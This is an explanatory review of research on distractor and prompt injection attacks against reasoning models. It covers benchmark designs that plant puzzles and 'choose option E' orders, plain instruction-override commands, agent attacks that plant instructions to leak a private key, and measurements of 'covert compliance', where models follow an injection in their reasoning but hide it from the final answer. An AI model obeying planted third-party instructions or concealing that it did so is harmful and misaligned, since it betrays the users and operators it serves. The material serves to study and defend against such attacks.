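# Alignment training and the susceptibility of reasoning models to distractor injection

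## Reasoning models, how they are trained, and what counts as a distractor

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, in which it plans, calculates and checks its work, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach well known, and it brings large gains in mathematics and programming. It also makes distractors, meaning text in a prompt that is not part of the task, more harmful, because a model that meets an unrelated puzzle may start working on it. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that distractors can cut the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 60%, and that certain alignment techniques make the weakness worse. Whether alignment training has that effect depends a good deal on what counts as alignment training and how distraction is measured.

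Distractor injection mainly arises when a model reads text that other people wrote, such as web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs or answers it has to grade. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model judging between two answers. The writer of one answer hides a hard maths problem in it, along with an instruction to award a higher score if the model solves the problem. The judge works on the problem and then picks the answer that contained it.

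Distractors can lower a model's scores even when no attacker is involved. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models tools, including a document retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean prompts, but when the prompts contained irrelevant material, the same models did worse with the tools than without them. Lee and colleagues attributed this to the models trusting the tools' output too much.

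### What each stage of training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and in openly documented models it usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) set out this order and introduced the name of the last stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) followed the same order for a reasoning model. Much of the research on the effects of post-training uses these models because both teams published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of every stage.

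Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability it gives to their words. The Olmo 3 team collected about 2.3 million examples for its reasoning models, with chains of thought mostly from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements that one answer is better than another. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from an SFT model. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

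Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective, drift penalty included, reduces to a single loss that developers can minimise on a fixed set of comparisons:

$$\text{loss for one comparison} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

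Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The score $s(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. The full loss is the average over all comparisons in the set.

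At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both scores are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the scores differ by $\log 4$, $\sigma(\log 4)$ is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order affect its weights most. The formula has no term for truth, safety or staying on task, so what DPO teaches depends on who made the pairs and how.

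Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In Olmo 3, the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program compares only the final result with the reference answer, so a chain of thought that includes irrelevant steps but reaches the right answer gets the same credit as one without them.

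### Why RLVR often goes by the name of alignment

Alignment usually means getting a model to act on human intentions and values, whereas rewarding correct sums looks like training for capability. RLVR is still called alignment partly because it inherited its machinery and its place in the pipeline from RLHF, replacing the reward model with a verification program. Many researchers also use "alignment" for post-training as a whole. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, describes DPO and RLVR as the subjective and objective forms of "post-training alignment". Zhang and colleagues use the word just as loosely, and their remark about alignment techniques is based on comparing the same model before and after RLVR.

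Actual training recipes further blur the line between alignment and capability training. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage are general chat, where a language model grades the answers because a program can't. Its preference tuning, meanwhile, aims at capability, though Ettinger and colleagues note that earlier work treated that stage mainly as a way to bring models closer to human values. They took the preferred answer in each pair from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker relative, so the two differed mostly in reasoning quality.

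The name of a training stage also does not predict its effect on safety. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on its developers' safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model rose over the same stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. The two teams used different test suites, so only the direction of change can be compared. "Alignment makes models more distractible" could therefore refer to either of two quite different procedures, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

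### Four kinds of distractor

The mildest kind of distractor is irrelevant content, such as the shopkeeper's age in a school maths problem about the price of apples. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant information, and found that this information disrupts both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used longer distractors: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and "hard negatives", which are passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

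A harmless extra instruction is a reasonable request about the form of the answer, such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that after DPO the open model OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request that ended with such an instruction, though it refused the same request without it. They call this distractor-triggered compliance. The instruction is a legitimate part of the prompt and the model should follow it, but it counts as a distractor because it should not affect whether the model refuses.

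An injected task is an instruction to do different work that comes from someone other than the model's legitimate user or operator. The maths problem in the judged answer is an example. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can add text to the user's prompt but cannot see the model's weights or the operator's instructions, and the model can never satisfy both the added task and the real one.

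Some cases are borderline. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked models to translate, proofread or rewrite texts that looked like instructions. Given a maths problem to translate into Chinese, a model may solve it instead. The user supplied the text in good faith, and nobody else wants the model to solve the problem. The error resembles the one that an injected task produces, which suggests that injection works partly because models have trouble telling data from instructions, whoever wrote them.

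A corrupted step is an error inserted into the model's own chain of thought. For example, a problem involves 3 apples, someone changes the number to 7 in a line of the reasoning, and the model has to continue from there. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) classify the results by whether the model ignores the change, notices and corrects it, or carries it through to a wrong answer. This stretches the definition of a distractor a little, since the error is in the reasoning rather than the original prompt. Jia and Mu argue that it stands in for ordinary situations, such as a wrong tool output partway through the work, or notes from another model that a supervising model reads as its own.

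Results differ sharply between these kinds of distractor. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven sorts of change to models' reasoning, from paraphrases and random characters to invented mathematical facts, and found that the models mostly recovered. One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When Zhang and colleagues injected coding tasks, what appears to be the same model fell from 56.4% to 10.2% on an instruction-following benchmark. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model that can recover from a bad step in its own reasoning evidently won't always resist an injected task.

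None of the four kinds of distractor is a jailbreak, in which someone words a prompt to get the model to do something it has learned to refuse. Irrelevant content, injected tasks and corrupted steps can all make a model fail at an innocent task, with no refusal involved. The harmless extra instruction comes closest, because the outcome is the same as in a successful jailbreak. But the added phrase involves no deception or pressure, and Xiao and Aranguri point out that ordinary users add such phrases all the time. Someone who learned of the effect and used it on purpose would be jailbreaking the model.

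### What it means to be more susceptible

Clean accuracy is a model's score on a benchmark with no distractor in the prompt. Accuracy under distraction is its score on the same benchmark with distractors added. The drop is the difference between them, which researchers report either in percentage points or as a share of the clean score.

Take two invented models and a benchmark of 100 questions.

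| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks sturdier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50 | 60 | |
| Accuracy under distraction | 30 | 33 | B |
| Drop in points | 20 | 27 | A |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 40% | 45% | A |

Model B answers more questions correctly under distraction, but distraction also lowers its accuracy more. Lee and colleagues' tests with hard negatives show the same pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash but dropped further, from an average of 77.8 to 48.0, compared with 70.6 to 45.6 for Flash.

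For someone choosing a model to deploy among messy documents, accuracy under distraction matters most. Choosing a measure takes more care when the claim is about the effect of training. Suppose a training stage improves a model's accuracy on both clean and distracting prompts, but more on the clean ones. The drop between the two scores grows, and anyone who looks only at the drop will report that the stage made the model more distractible. A gap that widens only because the clean score went up is weak evidence of damage. The evidence is much stronger if accuracy under distraction itself falls.

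Another measure compares results question by question. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model solved the clean item and failed it with the distractor in place. Attack success among solved items is the number of these failures divided by the number of items solved when clean. The averages in the table give only a lower bound for this rate. Model B lost at least 27 of its 60 correct answers, or 45%. If it also got 4 questions right under distraction that it had missed when clean, it lost 31 of the 60, or nearly 52%. The plain attack success rate is instead the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions, whether or not it also completes the original task.

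To compare all nine of their models on an equal footing, von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, which skews the set towards easy ones. When Jia and Mu applied the same kinds of textual corruption to two benchmarks, the errors carried through to the final answer in 22.3% of cases on a general-knowledge test and 40.9% on a harder reasoning test. Near-perfect recovery on problems that every model can solve may therefore not hold for problems at the edge of a model's ability.

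Accuracy also doesn't reflect distraction when a model spends thousands of words on the injected puzzle but still answers the real question correctly. So in addition to accuracy, Zhang and colleagues report a distraction rate, which is the share of responses in which another language model detects that the answer or the reasoning followed the distractor.

### What a comparison between models can show

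The simplest comparison is between different models. It shows how widely susceptibility varies but little about why, because models from two companies differ in size, data and every stage of training.

Comparing successive checkpoints of one model is a better way to isolate the effect of a training stage. If susceptibility jumps between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, the DPO stage caused the jump. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used this method on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found that the rate at which it gave in to a user's opinion more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of its data. When the same study repeated the DPO stage on different subsets of the preference pairs, it got clearly different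 rates.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied answers were in meaning for two lines of Olmo 3 that went through the same three training stages on different data. After SFT, the reasoning line had lost 62% of the original model's variety and the direct-answer line 38%. DPO then removed a further 4 percentage points from the reasoning line and 23 from the direct-answer line. A finding about DPO from one training recipe may therefore not hold for another, and the same caution applies to findings about distraction.

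The remaining comparison keeps the weights fixed and turns thinking on or off. Karouzos and colleagues turned it off by prefilling an empty thinking section, so that the model went straight to its answer. They warn that the models never saw this condition in training, and accuracy fell by 18% on school maths problems and 32% on harder geometry, even without distractors. Some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen 3 family, have a built-in switch between the two modes, which makes the test fairer. Even then, the comparison isolates only the effect of writing a chain of thought at inference. Both modes use the same post-trained weights, so a gap between them can't show which training stage produced it.

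## How far injected tasks throw reasoning models off

Researchers have measured the effect of injected tasks on reasoning models more directly than that of any other kind of distractor. The fullest measurements come from Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, who in October 2025 inserted unrelated puzzles into ordinary test questions and counted the wrong answers. Accuracy fell by a large amount, but it is harder to say how much of the drop the puzzles caused, because each one came with an instruction about what to answer.

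### How the benchmark works

The attacker can only add text to the user's message, while the real task is in the operator's system prompt. The study does not cover attacks that poison the training data.

To build an injection, the researchers pick a puzzle, write an order stating what the attacker wants, join the two into a block marked as a hidden instruction, and place the block at the start, middle or end of the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, the order is always to choose option E. When the model is judging two answers, the order is to score one of them higher.

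There are five types of puzzle. Three are hard: problems from the 2025 AIME (a US mathematics competition), programming-contest problems, and logic puzzles whose clues determine who lives in which house. The other two ask the model to close the open brackets in a long string or do a short calculation with random numbers. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran plain injections with no puzzle, such as a bare command or a demand to disregard earlier instructions. They kept the attacker's instruction and the injection positions the same and reported the average of four such attacks.

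The injections went into five benchmarks:

- MMLU-Redux, about 3,000 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge
- MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems
- IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form
- the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls outside tools correctly over several steps
- JudgeLM, in which the model decides which of two answers is better

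The researchers tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four small open models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output, Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They left thinking switched on in Claude and the Qwen models.

To measure the distraction rate, a language model judges the final answer and the chain of thought separately. It marks a response as distracted if the response follows the injected instruction or includes any work on the injected puzzle, even if it also answers the real question. It does not mark a response as distracted if the response identifies the injected text as a distraction.

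Accuracy and the distraction rate sometimes conflict. With competition problems injected into MATH-500, Claude's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 95.7%, yet the judge marked 40.5% of its final answers as distracted. On IFEval, injected coding problems cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 88.0% to 8.1%, but the judge found no distraction in any response. Either the judge missed the distraction or the answers failed for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring distraction needs a more reliable method, so accuracy is the safer guide.

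### How much accuracy the models lost

DeepSeek-R1's scores fell nearly to zero on three of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux it fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of puzzle. On MATH-500 it fell from 96.1% to at most 3.5%, and as a judge from 70.5% to at most 1.2%. It did better on IFEval, where it fell from 88.0% to between 8.1% and 44.5%, and on tool use, where it fell from 49.8% to between 9.2% and 44.2%.

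Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much steadier. Its MMLU-Redux score fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, and it lost less than 8 points on IFEval, tool use and judging. Its largest drops were in mathematics. Logic puzzles lowered its MATH-500 score from 98.0% to 69.2%, and a random calculation lowered it to 74.4%, but a competition problem lowered it by only 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also noticed across models that an easy puzzle can lower scores as much as a hard one.

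They also report that Qwen-3-4B is consistently more robust than the larger Qwen-3-8B. The difference is clear on MMLU-Redux, where the 4B model scored between 7.9% and 23.1% under injection and the 8B model never scored above 12.8%, despite its higher clean score. On the other benchmarks the two are close to even. The 8B model did better with three of the five puzzle types on IFEval and three of the five on tool use, and both models scored at or near zero as judges. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that larger models are more robust, but much weaker evidence that they are less robust.

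The position of the injection mattered as well. Averaged over the experiments, accuracy dropped by 60.4% relative to the clean baseline when the block came at the end of the message, 52.5% when it came in the middle and 48.7% when it came at the start. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the most recent instruction. The "up to 60%" in the paper's abstract matches the average for the end position, and some individual drops were much larger, such as R1's on MMLU-Redux.

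### Is it the puzzle or the order?

Zhang and colleagues call their attack "reasoning distraction" and distinguish it from ordinary prompt injection. Easy puzzles worked about as well as hard ones, so they suggest that the mere presence of extra reasoning destabilises the models. Their data support this on some benchmarks but not others.

The puzzle texts contain instructions to solve the puzzle first and then continue with the evaluation. A model could follow these and still answer the real question correctly, but not if it also follows the order to choose option E.

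R1's scores on MMLU-Redux support the same conclusion. MMLU questions have four options, A to D, so a confused model that was guessing would still get about a quarter of them right. A score below 1% means that the model was choosing something that could never be correct or not answering the question, as it would if it obeyed the injected instruction.

Plain injections allow a more direct test because they contain the order without a puzzle. Each cell below gives accuracy with no injection, then average accuracy across the five puzzle types, then accuracy with plain injections.

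| Model | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Tool use (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 / 87.6 / 88.9 | 93.1 / 88.5 / 86.7 | 55.3 / 53.2 / 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 / below 1 / below 1 | 88.0 / 30.3 / 47.7 | 49.8 / 26.8 / 46.2 |
| Llama 8B (trained on R1 output) | 63.2 / 40.4 / 50.4 | 56.4 / 26.3 / 53.3 | 32.9 / 22.9 / 33.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 / 14.8 / 15.3 | 83.0 / 37.0 / 49.0 | 56.4 / 43.4 / 56.6 |
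| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 / about 4 / 1.6 | 85.0 / 36.2 / 42.5 | 55.6 / 42.1 / 55.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 / 10.6 / 13.1 | 43.3 / 19.7 / 26.8 | 28.0 / 20.2 / 21.9 |

On MMLU-Redux, puzzles generally hurt the models little more than a plain injected command did. Qwen-3-8B scored 1.56% with the plain command, slightly below its average with a puzzle, and only the Llama model scored much lower with puzzles. Results were similar on MATH-500, where plain injections reduced Qwen-3-4B to 6.0% and Phi to 8.1%, about as low as the most damaging puzzle did.

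On IFEval and tool use, by contrast, something about working on the puzzle does harm of its own. On IFEval, puzzles lowered the five open models' scores by 6 to 27 points more than plain commands did. On tool use, plain commands changed the Llama and Qwen models' scores by less than a point, while puzzles lowered them by 10 to 14 points. These benchmarks probably differ from the others because an attacker can dictate a short answer, such as a letter, in one sentence, but a correct series of tool calls has no obvious place for a dictated answer. The case for a distinct "reasoning distraction" therefore rests mainly on these two benchmarks, though the largest drops come from the others.

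A November 2026 experiment helps separate the effect of extra work from the effect of a hostile instruction. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B maths word problems along with a separate multiplication and asked it to report both results. Its accuracy on the word problems fell from 94.5% to 89.5%. In the Amazon benchmark, injecting an arithmetic puzzle with an instruction attached lowered the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.4% to 21.6%.

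The two tests differ in other ways. MATH-500 has harder questions, the Amazon calculation has more steps, and the answer format that Gupta and colleagues required left little room for a long chain of thought. Still, the gap between a 5-point loss and a 73-point loss suggests that an extra calculation is not enough by itself to cause a large loss. What the injected instruction demands and whether the model accepts its authority probably matter more.

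### Following the injection without mentioning it

Zhang and colleagues also used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to sort the distracted responses by how openly the reasoning model followed the injection. In implicit compliance, the model goes straight to the puzzle in its chain of thought without noting that the instruction is out of place. In overt compliance, the model says that it is following the injected instruction. In covert compliance, the model carries out the injected task in its chain of thought but gives no hint of it in the final answer.

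| Share of distracted responses (%) | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 24 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 6 | 75 |
| Llama 8B (trained on R1 output) | 57 | 13 | 30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8 | 56 | 36 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19 | 39 | 42 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 44 | 2 | 54 |

The R1 figure worries the researchers because many products show users only the final answer. Claude's 30% and R1's 75% are shares of distracted responses only, and R1 had far more of these than Claude, so the practical gap between them is wider than it appears in the table.

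The labels are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report no check of them against human readers. They also give no sample size. Every share is a whole number, which would fit a sample of 100 responses per model, and with samples that small a 10-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

"Concealment" is also a strong word for some of these cases. A single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out the injection whether or not the model is hiding anything. The plain command that the researchers print as an example also includes an instruction not to mention the injection, so the model may sometimes omit it because it is following that instruction.

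Attackers do, however, care about hiding the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack normally counted only if the agent performed a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. For example, a planted email might get an assistant to mark an urgent contract message as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (roughly 3%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

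Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition doesn't show how often models stay silent without being prompted to, because participants designed their attacks to be silent.

### Innocent clutter in 2026 tests

The side multiplication was one small part of the study by Gupta and colleagues. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, uses prompts that are cluttered but not written by an attacker. Each prompt contains one target problem among several others and ends by repeating the target question, with an instruction to answer only that. The researchers changed one feature of the presentation at a time and kept the problem and its answer fixed.

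The features were the number of other problems, their similarity to the target, a second task, the order of the statements, and whether a detail stayed implicit. Each problem required tracing a chain of transformations, solving an arithmetic word problem, or inferring a rule about symbols from examples. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 200 problems in each condition.

Quantity alone had a modest effect on the word problems. Nineteen extra problems lowered average accuracy from 89.3% to 86.8%, and 49 lowered it to 75.3%. Rule inference accuracy fell much sooner, from 75.5% to 41.9% with nine extra sets of examples. Gupta and colleagues explain that each extra set suggests another rule the model might apply. Distractors that resembled the target lowered rule inference accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0%. But accuracy on the transformation chains rose from 93.8% to 97.8%, since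 the names in the question already identify the right chain.

Reordering lowered accuracy on the word problems the most. Interleaving the lines of all the problems in a prompt cut it from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though the prompt still contained every fact.

A repeat of part of the test used real documents with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models. The models had to find the right passage in a legal contract, and the score measured word overlap with the correct passage. Adding 49 chunks from other contracts lowered GPT-5 from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 78.0 to 53.6. The open Qwen3-32B lost about as much, falling from 76.1 to 49.7, so the frontier models of late 2025 were no better than this smaller model at resisting clutter in a long prompt.

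The gap between the models was wider on questions about scientific papers. Six extra papers lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 15 points and Qwen3-32B's by 31.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell a cluttered prompt from a cleaner version of it, using 30 statistics of a model's internal activity before it writes its first word. They scored the classifier by how often it rates a cluttered prompt higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone is enough to detect extra problems, but on the other four kinds of clutter it averaged 0.57, while the classifier averaged 0.91.

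The classifier still recognised extra problems when they were left out of its training (0.99), but it was near chance on a second task (0.46) and on lookalike problems (0.58) when those were left out. Different distractors don't seem to leave a common trace in the model, which makes it less surprising that a model can resist one type and be distracted by another.

Reasoning models have no uniform advantage here either. Lee and colleagues reported drops of up to 80% from irrelevant context across 11 datasets. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) has a cleaner design, in which a deduction always takes four steps and is surrounded by up to 128 irrelevant rules. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b stayed at 100% with all 128 rules, while the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64, the most it was tested with. Some models without reasoning training stayed highly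 reliable throughout.

### Injected tasks against 2026 agents

Newer work on injected tasks mostly concerns agents, which use tools as well as answering questions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system. They planted harmful instructions, such as one to upload a private security key, in the files, settings and program output that the agent would read. Over 26,220 attacked runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%.

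Accuracy on the user's task would miss much of the effect of injection, as GPT-5's results show. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, slightly more often than without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often mistook the planted instruction for a legitimate step and did both tasks. The Amazon benchmark can't capture that outcome because its planted instructions were chosen to conflict with the user's task.

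Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4, the later model, had a rate of 12.6%, but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate than both, at 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early.

The same team's judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to miss successful attacks, so the real rates may be higher. When the team replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 102 worked again, so the software around a model evidently blocks some attacks.

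Anthropic's newest models do much better in tests by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external injection benchmark.

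The near-total collapse of 2025 therefore doesn't show how the best current models behave under attack. However, these tests count harmful actions, so a model could score well on them even if a planted puzzle still makes its answers worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also advises caution when comparing results between companies, because Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models.

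### Why the gap between Claude and DeepSeek-R1 has no single cause

With puzzles injected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept at least 84.9% on MMLU-Redux and R1 kept less than 1%. This comparison can't show whether R1's reinforcement learning or Anthropic's safety training caused the gap, because the two companies' models differ in much more than any one training stage. Anthropic may have trained Claude specifically to resist injections, but the benchmark can't show whether it did.

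The test conditions also differed. Claude ran with a thinking budget of half its token limit and some randomness in its answers, while R1 ran with a custom prompt format that had its own special markers. The format could matter a good deal, because the injected instructions compete with the operator's, and models rely partly on formatting to tell them apart.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama learned to reason by imitating R1, yet on MATH-500 it kept between 56.7% and 77.9% where R1 kept at most 3.5%. If R1's way of reasoning were the only cause of its vulnerability, Llama should have inherited more of that vulnerability. But Llama also has a different base model and never went through R1's reinforcement learning, so comparing the two doesn't show which training stage is responsible either.

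*INFUSE* shows how such comparisons mislead. Models that took more steps on clean tasks also had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5 across models. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs of the same model, the correlation was zero, so run length alone doesn't explain the correlation across models.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about alignment techniques on a single pair of checkpoints, the open model OLMo 2 before and after RLVR, not on Claude and R1.

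## Whether thinking longer protects against distraction

Users can often lengthen, shorten or switch off a reasoning model's chain of thought, but they can't undo its training. People who argue over whether reasoning makes models easier to distract often don't say whether they mean the training or the chain of thought.

Only tests that vary the amount of thinking while keeping the model's weights fixed can show whether thinking longer protects against distraction. A correlation between long chains of thought and wrong answers is not enough, because the model chooses the length itself and tends to write more when a question is hard. Zhang and colleagues left thinking on in all their runs, so their results can't show whether more or less of it would have helped against the distractor puzzles.

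### OpenAI's experiments with o1

The best-known evidence that thinking longer helps comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while asking them for different amounts of reasoning. They had not trained the models against these attacks, and they increased the reasoning the same way OpenAI does to improve ordinary performance.

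In one group of tests, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then solve a maths problem. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Some attacks filled this space with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote up to 25 versions of the text, revising it after each failure. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and the success rate of the example-filled attacks tended to zero at any fixed attack length.

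A web-browsing test more closely resembled real prompt injection. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word instead. More reasoning cut the success rate of these instructions to zero in most settings. The result was similar when the model read a series of web results and the last one contained the planted instruction.

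Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle levels were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so this is weaker evidence of a steady trend than the automated tests.

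### Where extra reasoning did not help o1

More reasoning gave little protection when an attacking model rewrote requests for harmful information. The attacker could usually remove the obvious bad intent within a few attempts, which left it unclear whether answering broke any rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the policy. They think extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't determine what an unclear one requires.

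A little reasoning can even help the attacker. An attack that asked for seven times the right answer failed at the lowest reasoning levels, probably because the model couldn't carry out the extra step. With more reasoning, the attack's success rate rose, then fell towards zero. The puzzles in the Amazon benchmark also take work to solve, so models might likewise be most vulnerable to them at some middle amount of reasoning.

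The OpenAI team also saw models get stuck in long, unproductive chains of thought, which they called "nerd sniping". At each requested level of reasoning, they compared the longest 5% of responses with those of median length. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest responses at every level but the lowest. The team's automated attacker sometimes found prompts that made a model spend its effort on an unrelated task. They called this a distraction attack, nine months before Zhang and colleagues published a systematic test of the idea.

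The nerd-sniping result is consistent with the main one. Asking for more reasoning lowered attack success on average, but attacks succeeded more often when a response was unusually long for its reasoning level. Some prompts may be more confusing, which would both lengthen the response and help the attack. The experiment can't rule out that the extra length itself also helped the attack.

Attackers can also get a model to think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and made it easier to attack, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. Developers can easily detect this attack by watching for unusually short chains of thought.

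### Longer thinking in open models

OpenAI gave few details of how it controlled the amount of reasoning, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test on the same models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). If a model reached its budget, they ended its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

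The injection test gave each model a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 thinking tokens and about 75% with 16,000, and most other models improved too. On harmful requests, longer thinking made little difference, as OpenAI had also found earlier.

Wu and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. A model that thinks longer has more chance to notice that rule and apply it. Part of the gain may also come from how they shortened the thinking. Models are rarely cut off after 100 tokens in training, so the low end of the range may understate how well a model does when it thinks briefly without being cut off.

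The picture reverses when the chain of thought itself counts. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained text that followed the hidden instruction, whatever the final answer was. On this measure, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. They explain the fall with a simple piece of probability. If every token has at least a small chance $p$ of introducing unwanted text, then for a chain of $L$ tokens

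$$\Pr[\text{unwanted text appears}] \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Text already written in a chain of thought can't be removed, so this measure can only get worse as the chain grows. Wu and colleagues say that it matters little for ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker wants to change the final answer. It matters more when the reasoning is visible and the prompt contains a secret. Zhang and colleagues' distraction rate has a similar bias, since any work on the puzzle in the chain of thought counts as distraction.

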